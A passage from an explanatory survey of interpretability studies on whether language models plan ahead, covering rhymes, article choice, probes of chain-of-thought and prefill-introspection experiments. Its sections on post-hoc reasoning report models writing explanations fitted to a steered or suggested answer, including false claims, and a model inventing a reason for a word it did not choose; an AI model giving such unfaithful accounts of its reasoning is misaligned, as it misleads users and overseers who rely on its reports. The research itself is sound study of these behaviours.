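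They found similar effects in answers to questions. In one pair, some questions called for "an eye" and others for "a heart". Steering from the first answer toward the second made "an" less common and "a" more common, again in all 23 models.

In a last test, on Gemma3 27B alone, the researchers asked how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. The model normally continues "Now there" with "are 3". Steering it toward questions with the answer 1 produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. The steering vector must have carried something about the number as well as the verb, because when the researchers typed "is" into the answer themselves, the model never wrote "1". But this example worked unusually well. Over the whole test set, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

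### The right article, but little planning in verse

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion from studying five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On questions like the one about financial records, all five wrote "a" correctly more than 80% of the time. Only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". In a related task about dogs, the smaller models could calculate that one was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their errors were not simply due to lacking the answer.

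Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, small auxiliary networks that divide each layer's computation into features. At the end of the prompt, they found features for words like "accountant". Switching these features off made the models worse at writing "an". On questions that the models had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made the models much better, while boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. These changes had little effect on "a", probably because a model can choose the more common article by default and needs the noun only to override that choice.

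They also considered a simpler explanation, that the representation of "accountant" directly raises the score of "an" because the network stores the two in similar ways. When they boosted the feature but froze all the others, most of the effect vanished, so most of it must pass through other features that favor one article over the other. Another objection is that the network may treat "an accountant" as a single unit spread over two words. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan for the number in "there is 1 dog left", where the words are much less likely to be stored as a unit.

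So the 14-billion-parameter model plans over a distance of one word. Couplets require planning over a whole line, and the evidence for that was mostly negative. The researchers had five models complete couplets from 985 first lines. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel counts as a rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen traced how the larger models produce rhymes. The model shows little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. As the line nears its end, features that mark this become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The model picks up features there for the sound, such as "-ayed", and uses them to choose a word like "laid".

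They then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. In the two largest models, the second line ended with the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which satisfies the definition of forward planning. To check for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and had the model finish each while they kept steering toward the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the steered line had been chosen to fit the new rhyme, the model should have completed that line with the new rhyme more often than the original. It did so about equally often for both.

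The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in simple children's stories, the models often wrote the word. Only a few of the results were also coherent and adapted the phrase around the word, as in "had a recurring dream", though larger models produced a greater share of these.

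### Looking back at the rhyme word

The Qwen-3 results suggest a rival explanation for good rhymes. The word to rhyme with stays in the text, so the model doesn't need to carry a plan through the second line. It can begin with any suitable words and look back at the rhyme word when the line is nearly complete.

To tell these possibilities apart, Ma and Rui compared the rhyme word at the end of the first line with the line break after it. In "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the hidden states at "fright" naturally contain information about that word. If the hidden states at the line break also contain information about the rhyme, and the model relies on it there, then the model has moved that information to a new position before the second line starts.

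They first trained probes on couplets from Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than one token later. Gemma-3 showed an advantage at every size, but the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models showed no clear advantage. By this measure, the large models seem to prepare a rhyme in advance.

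Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui prepared five pairs of prompts that differed only in the rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced the hidden states at one position with those from the other prompt and counted how often the second line switched to the other prompt's rhyme. The table shows the percentages for replacing the states in all layers at once.

| Model | States replaced at the rhyme word | States replaced at the line break |
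|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced the states in a single layer, they redirected 63% of its lines at the best layer (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the rate varied from 40% to 90% between the five pairs. Steering vectors, tested on many more prompts, gave the same result for the largest model in each family.

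In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break at around the 30th of 62 layers. Ma and Rui attributed most of this transfer to five attention heads, the units that copy information from earlier positions. Changing only what these five heads carried redirected 57% of lines, nearly as many as replacing the whole hidden state. Changing random sets of heads had no effect.

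The high figures for the rhyme word fit both explanations, because anything copied from that word to the line break changes with it. The low figures for the line break are more informative, but they don't prove that the other models don't use it. The original rhyme word was still in the text, and a model that uses both positions may rely on the word when the two conflict. The animal patching test had a similar weakness, because it also replaced the states at only one position.

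Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend on the line break alone. Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to the rhyme word, to the line break, or to both. It had trouble rhyming only when they blocked both.

### Why the conclusions differ

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism that starts at 1 billion parameters, while Ma and Rui find a causally active plan at the line break in one model out of 14. But their measurements agree quite well. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B.

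In the other models, the universal result depends on steering at the rhyme word, usually in the lower layers, where the hidden state still mostly represents the word itself. Adding the vector there is much like changing "brick" to "pain" in the prompt. A model that attends back to the rhyme word only when it produces the rhyme would also pass this test. Maar and colleagues count this behavior as forward planning because their definition requires only an earlier representation of some property of the later word, and "brick" shares its rhyming sound with that word. Ma and Rui describe the same behavior as conditioning on the rhyme word.

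| Experiment | Models | Where the researchers intervened in couplets | Did earlier words prepare for the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's carrot couplet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in the published examples |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features active before the rhyme | No |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, up to 32 billion parameters | Mostly the rhyme word | Yes, more than chance in all models |
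| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | Little |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, up to 70 billion parameters | Rhyme word and line break | Not tested |

The last column shows a real difference. Maar and colleagues found backward planning in Qwen3 models, while Hanna and Ameisen found little. Their tests of the earlier words differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so even a slight preference for the rhyme in the remaining words can show up. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue to steer, so the model can get the new rhyme from that line whatever words come before the rhyme, and a slight preference may make no visible difference.

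The more sensitive test doesn't show when the preparation began. It removes only the last word, so "bathed in a golden" still suggests "light". A model that began preparing for the rhyme only three words before the end would pass. Maar and colleagues' analysis of Gemma2 9B suggests that much of the preparation happens late in the line. Two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect in their examples. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they significantly affected the next word only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line.

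Ma and Rui's results leave open whether even Gemma-3-27B plans backward from the rhyme. They gave the model the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and scored only the rhyme. They show that the model stores the rhyme at the line break and uses it, but not that it chooses the rest of the line to fit the rhyme.

Open models often seem to keep a rhyme's sound available and adjust the last few words to fit it. It seems much rarer for a model to choose a specific word before the line starts and build the whole line around it, and Haiku's couplets are still the clearest examples of this.

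### Why would training teach a model to look ahead?

A base model learns only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why it would compute anything about later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two possible reasons. One is pre-caching, where the network computes something to help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. The other is breadcrumbs, where the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

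Pre-caching is possible because later positions can attend to earlier hidden states. Let ℓⱼ be the model's error in predicting the token after position j, and let θᵢ be the weights as the network uses them at position i. The training signal is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the current position. Those with j > i adjust the computation at an earlier position to reduce a later error, and so encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models without these later-error terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the models were.

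Myopic training did much worse than normal training on an artificial task. The model read a series of random numbers and sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and output the sum. Computing each value as its number arrives is much easier than computing all ten at the end. In one version of the task, the error was 0.003 with normal training and 1.03 with myopic training, which is not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

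Ordinary text gave a different result. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had a prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had an error of 5.33. Blocking pre-caching therefore removed only about 6% of what the model gained from context. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs. The increase in error from myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which fits the later finding that planning improves with scale.

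These averages are weak evidence about rhymes, because few tokens in ordinary text are the last word of a couplet. A model could plan every couplet it wrote without much effect on its average error.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third reason. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one position also appears at others, where it may have no use. They trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it also represented squares that made no difference to the next move, though less accurately than those that did. Both pre-caching and the shared weights contributed to this.

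Shared weights may also explain why Ma and Rui's probes could find the rhyme at line breaks where the model didn't seem to rely on it. The computation that prepares a rhyme near the end of a line may run at the line break as well.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why backward planning develops late. In the first stage of training, the model is always given the correct preceding text. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies the word, and the model can still predict "accountant" from there. When a model trains on its own writing, it has to continue from any wrong article it writes, so reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan. Some evidence supports this. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, post-trained models generally showed more planning than their base versions. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B could solve the programming problems that needed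 no planning but did worse on those that did. The base model still planned in some cases, so they think post-training improves an existing ability.

How far ahead a model computes may also depend on what it has to write. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models that write strings according to a formal grammar with models that find paths through a network of points. Before the first output token, the grammar models' hidden states had information mainly about the next few tokens, while those of the path-finding models also had comparatively more about later steps. This makes sense because a path that starts in the wrong direction may never reach its goal. But the measure, like a probe's accuracy, doesn't show that the models used the information.

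None of these experiments covers the leading models of 2026. Planning became stronger with size within several model families, so the 2026 models may well plan further ahead than Haiku did. But size alone isn't enough, since Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open model tested, barely responded at the line break.

Written reasoning gives a model another way to reach a fixed ending. As with a secret number, it can write down its choice of rhyme and reread it later. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning. Even the ChatGPT of early 2023 could do a version of this. When Benzon told it to plan a story, tell the story and attach the plan at the end, it wrote the plan first and then a story that followed the plan. A model that plans in writing can reach a difficult ending without having represented it before it began to reason. A test of hidden planning therefore has to switch the reasoning off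 or examine the hidden states before the ending first appears in the text.

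## If every sample gives the same answer, was it computed in advance?

If a model gives the same reply in every sample, each token had a probability close to one when the model sampled it. This doesn't show whether the model computed the reply in advance. The network may have computed the last word before it wrote the first, or only when it reached the last. Which is more likely depends on whether the reply comes from the prompt, the weights, a single forward pass, or reasoning that the model writes along the way.

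### Copying from the prompt

Given the instruction "Reply with exactly this sentence: The cat sat on the mat", the model only has to copy. It can do this mostly with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated passage with help from a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the model has just written "The cat". The earlier head has added information about the preceding token to each token's hidden state, so the state at "sat" in the prompt indicates that "cat" came before it. The induction head at the newly written "cat" attends to that position and raises the score of "sat" as the next token. Once the decoder has picked "sat", the next forward pass raises the score of "on" in the same way.

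The network doesn't need "mat" until it has written "the". It represents "mat" earlier, where the word appears in the prompt, but it would do so even if the user had only asked for a word count. Matching can't supply the first word, so the network has to use the instruction to find it. Matching also works badly when the same few tokens occur in many places, as Wen and colleagues showed with long strings of zeros and ones.

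Even when a model copies a sentence perfectly, we learn little about what else its hidden states contain. In one experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence and added a vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", to the hidden states at the sentence's tokens. Lindsey then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, every model tested did both far more often than chance. Lindsey suggests that different attention heads retrieve the word and the sentence.

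### Reciting from memory

If you ask for the first verse of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", you also get the same words every time, but here they come from the weights. The verse appeared so often in the training text that each part makes the next token almost certain. The model can therefore recall it piece by piece, much as a person can recite the alphabet but may have to run through part of it to say which letter comes before Q.

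The weights store the whole verse before the model begins writing, but they also store it during unrelated conversations, so this doesn't show that the model has retrieved the last line when it writes the first. In a song with a refrain, the same words come before the second and third verses, so a model that relied only on the last few words could jump to the wrong verse. To avoid this, it has to use text from before the refrain, but it still doesn't have to compute later lines in advance.

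We can also ask the model for the last line directly. A correct reply would show that the model can retrieve the line without first reciting the rest, but not that it retrieves the line in advance whenever it recites the verse from the start.

### Facts and sums

If a user asks "What is 48 + 37?" and wants only the number, the reply has to start with the answer, so the network must compute at least part of it before writing anything. How much it must compute depends on how the answer is split into tokens. If "85" is a single token, the network must compute the whole sum in the first forward pass. If the model writes one digit at a time, the network has to compute only the 8 in that pass. To get 8 instead of 7, it has to detect that 8 + 7 is at least 10, but it can leave the 5 for the next pass.

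If a model replies "The answer is 85", it could compute the sum after writing "The answer is", so getting 85 in every sample doesn't show when the model computed it. Maar and colleagues steered models from answers such as "an eye" to "a heart" by intervening at or near the end of the question, which suggests that information about the answer is already present there. But their steering vectors came from questions with different answers, so a vector might change the model's representation of what the question is about rather than replace an answer it had already computed.

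A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of a calculation it can do one after another. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) included problems that seem to exceed this limit. One, called parity, asks whether a certain digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The models did about as well as random guessing when they had to answer immediately, and they had to count in writing to get it right.

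### Ten solutions, one answer

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 in writing, and ten samples all end in 408. Four of them add 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. Three add 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168. Two subtract 17 from 17 × 25 = 425, and one changes the problem to 34 × 12. The method has an entropy of 1.85 bits, and the answer has an entropy of zero. All four methods are correct, so they would lead to 408 even if the network had represented nothing about the product at the start. The written reasoning can therefore produce the answer even though knowing which method was used doesn't help to predict it.

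A researcher can test this by cutting off the reasoning at some point and adding words such as "The answer is". The table gives invented results for two models, with ten forced answers at each point. Each model gets 408 in all ten of its full solutions.

| Where the researcher forces an answer | Model that can answer at once | Model that needs the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 408 ten times | 408 twice, wrong eight times |
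| After "17 × 20 = 340" | 408 ten times | 408 six times, wrong four times |
| After "340 + 68" | 408 ten times | 408 ten times |

A correct forced answer shows that the network can compute the answer in a few forward passes. It doesn't show that the network does this without the added words, because they prompt it to answer, just as a question about a secret number adds new text to the game. A wrong forced answer is better evidence that the network hadn't computed the answer yet, though the unusual format may cause some errors. In multiple-choice tests, some matches are also lucky guesses. If a model can immediately answer 60% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, its forced answers will match its later ones about 70% of the time.

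In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) report a real case similar to the model that needs the steps. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, artificial puzzles in which a chain of rules or conditions leads to one of several candidates. With written reasoning, the model was right 98.7% of the time, so repeated attempts at a puzzle should nearly always agree. But a probe at the end of the prompt identified the final answer only 17.8% of the time, no better than chance. The probe's accuracy was still 18% sixteen tokens before the model named the answer in its conclusion, then rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

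A probe can miss information that is present. To check for this, Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the hidden states at points within the reasoning, and their probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength. This makes it less likely that the probe missed a real signal, although a natural signal could take a different form from the artificial one.

### Easy questions and hard ones

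In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced language models to answer before reasoning and again after every sentence of their reasoning. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often the forced answer stayed the same throughout, as a range across models and settings.

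| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing one of several software tools | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Math problems with a numeric answer | 8–31% |

In the paper's headline figure, Qwen3-4B's answer changes on only 32% of queries. This average includes the choice of tools, which hardly ever changes, and seems to leave out brief changes. On the math problems, the model's answer changed at least once 81% of the time.

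Datta and colleagues also found that the models kept writing long after the last change, with Qwen3-4B averaging 760 more tokens. Even on much harder tests, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after that point. They call much of this text redundant, and using a probe to choose when to stop saved about 500 tokens per query while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. But some of the text may check the answer, and no one can know that a check will find nothing wrong until it is done.

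Two other studies fit the same pattern. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after each step of grade-school math problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers that ended up correct were available after the first step. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on questions about future events, where no calculation leads to a certain answer. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions. Reasoning mostly raised the probability of the leading answer and improved performance by only 1.9 percentage points.

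Researchers can use probes to look for the answer in a model's hidden states without asking the model for it. Dong and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions in 2025, and Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did it for four kinds of yes-or-no question in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. Cox and colleagues ended their prompts with "Let's think step by step:" and recorded the hidden state at the colon. They subtracted the average state for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it went on to answer "yes". They then tested how well the resulting direction separated 500 new questions by the model's eventual answer. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B, where a probe score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

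| Question | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this behavior socially acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logic, where reasoning helped the most, with scores of only 0.69 to 0.78 for the other four models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the easier tasks, the probe may respond to a few telling words, such as "smartphone" in a sentence about ancient Rome. That is less of a problem here than it was for the animal in a story, because spotting the smartphone is enough to answer the question.

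Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) compared forced answers and probes with a third method, in which another model read the reasoning so far and reported any answer that reasoning pointed to. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model. They took easier questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and harder ones from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

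On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, while the text revealed the answer only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 replies, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how much the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy changed over the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For OpenAI's model, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker.

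Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. On MMLU, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

Even a confident early answer can change. In one example, the model had to work out what a piece of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the model began to reason about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Boppana and colleagues also found that reconsiderations and similar shifts were about half as common in replies where the probe was confident throughout, which suggests that these shifts often reflect real uncertainty.

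Xu and colleagues found that their probe's accuracy on parity, a hard problem, stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. This is expected, because one more digit can change the result from even to odd, so a partial count gives no clue to it.

Han and colleagues (November 2026) warn that an answer probe may detect the word the model is about to write and not its final answer. In their puzzles, at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely above chance. This doesn't undermine all early-answer probes. When they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was much easier to detect than the next mention. The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, so they can't tell which difference reversed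 the result.

### Explanations written to fit an answer

If an answer is available before the reasoning starts, the model may write the reasoning to support it. Cox and colleagues tested this by steering the model with their yes-or-no direction, which they added to the hidden states at every token after the prompt. This flipped many answers, while random directions of the same size flipped fewer. The explanations often changed along with the answers. In one case the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi, the soccer player, plays basketball, and then gave an answer that fit this claim. In other cases its facts were true but its conclusion didn't follow from them.

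This shows that the direction affects the answer. But the steering continued throughout the reasoning and the answer, so it doesn't show that the hidden state at the end of the prompt had already determined the answer. Changing only that state would be a better test.

Another experiment by Cox and colleagues suggests that later reasoning can often change an early answer. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually answer without reasoning. But when they inserted reasoning with a mistake in it, all five models followed it and changed their answers to more than half of the questions about anachronisms.

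The prompt can also supply the answer. Maar and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models nudged toward a wrong answer often wrote explanations that justified it. Maar and colleagues argue that such a model must be considering the suggested answer before it writes the explanation, and they count this as planning, as they do with a rhyme.

Suppose a user adds "I think it's B" to a question, and all ten samples explain why B is right. The network didn't have to compute B, because B was already in the prompt. The answer also may not have been fixed before the explanation began. The suggestion might make each step slightly more favorable to B, so that the answer emerges only near the end. Forcing an answer after every sentence could help distinguish these possibilities. If B is much more probable than the other options from the first sentence, the suggestion probably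 decided the answer early, whereas a slow rise in B's probability means the explanation helped produce the answer.

### Can a model tell that it didn't choose a word?

A prefilled word appears in every sample because someone other than the model typed it, so it isn't evidence of any computation. But the network would have predicted some word at that point, and asking it a question later may show whether it can use that prediction.

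Lindsey tested this in the same paper as the copying experiment. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. Lindsey repeated the conversation, but added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence's tokens, which come before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident significantly less often. In the published examples, it claimed to have meant "bread" and made up a reason.

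The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. As controls, Lindsey tried adding no vector, a vector for a different random word, and the matching vector only after the prefilled word. The timing mattered, since adding the matching vector that late had no similar effect.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, and appeared only in layers around the middle of the network. In a different test, Opus 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

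*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* explains the prefill result as a consistency check. Attention heads may compare the word in the reply with the prediction the network computed earlier, and the injected vector makes "bread" look like that prediction. Alternatively, the model may work out again what it would have said, using only the text. The text was the same with and without the vector, which seems to favor the consistency check.

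But a network can reread text only through its hidden states. In a forum discussion of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, one commenter gives the example of the German word "Brot". The network may translate it to "bread" at that word's position, and changing the hidden state there changes how the network uses the word later. Similarly, the vector may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a natural association without any stored intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but this only partly addresses the problem, because copying can rely on different information from judging what the sentence suggests.

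*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises another objection to such experiments, which is that an injected vector may simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. This objection applies more to the test in which the model had to report an injection than to the prefill test. In the prefill test, a vector for a random word should have increased "yes" answers too, but the vector for the matching word had a larger effect.

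Models can also disown a prefill without any injection. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models for simple preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then prefilled text that argued for the opposite choice. When asked whether someone had inserted the text, Claude Opus 4.5 said yes in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on how it had been inserted, and never said yes about its own text.

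Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the inserted text. Across the eight main models, these two behaviors were almost uncorrelated. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether a model called the text foreign, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual one. In one set of longer conversations, the test software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue. A model can therefore recognize someone else's words from how they look, without consulting an earlier prediction.

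Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a stored intention without using artificial vectors. They gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". In 50 samples per request, the post-trained model chose from far fewer topics than its base version. The researchers take this as a sign that the model commits to a topic before its first token. Repetition alone can't support that inference, but they also found that when the response was prefilled with words about another topic, such as "Haggis is", the model's later tokens were less predictable than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite effect.

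They then asked the model whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Before it replied, they replaced the cached keys and values of the open request with those of the request to describe haggis. After a real prefill about haggis, the model then answered that there had been none. In four of the five topics tested this way, the swap reduced the probability of reporting a prefill from at least 56% to below 1%. When the model had freely chosen another food, the swap could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This false report occurred in all eight topics for at least one timing of the swap.

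Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the user's tokens and compares the answer with it. However, the swap replaces everything the network computed from the request, not just an intended topic. After the swap, the model in effect processes a request to describe haggis, so an answer about haggis fits that request and one about pizza doesn't, whether or not the network ever stored a choice. A stronger test would swap two wordings of the same open request, one that usually leads to pizza and one that usually leads to sushi. Both wordings allow either food, so if the swap changed which answers the model disowned, a stored preference for one food would be a much better explanation.
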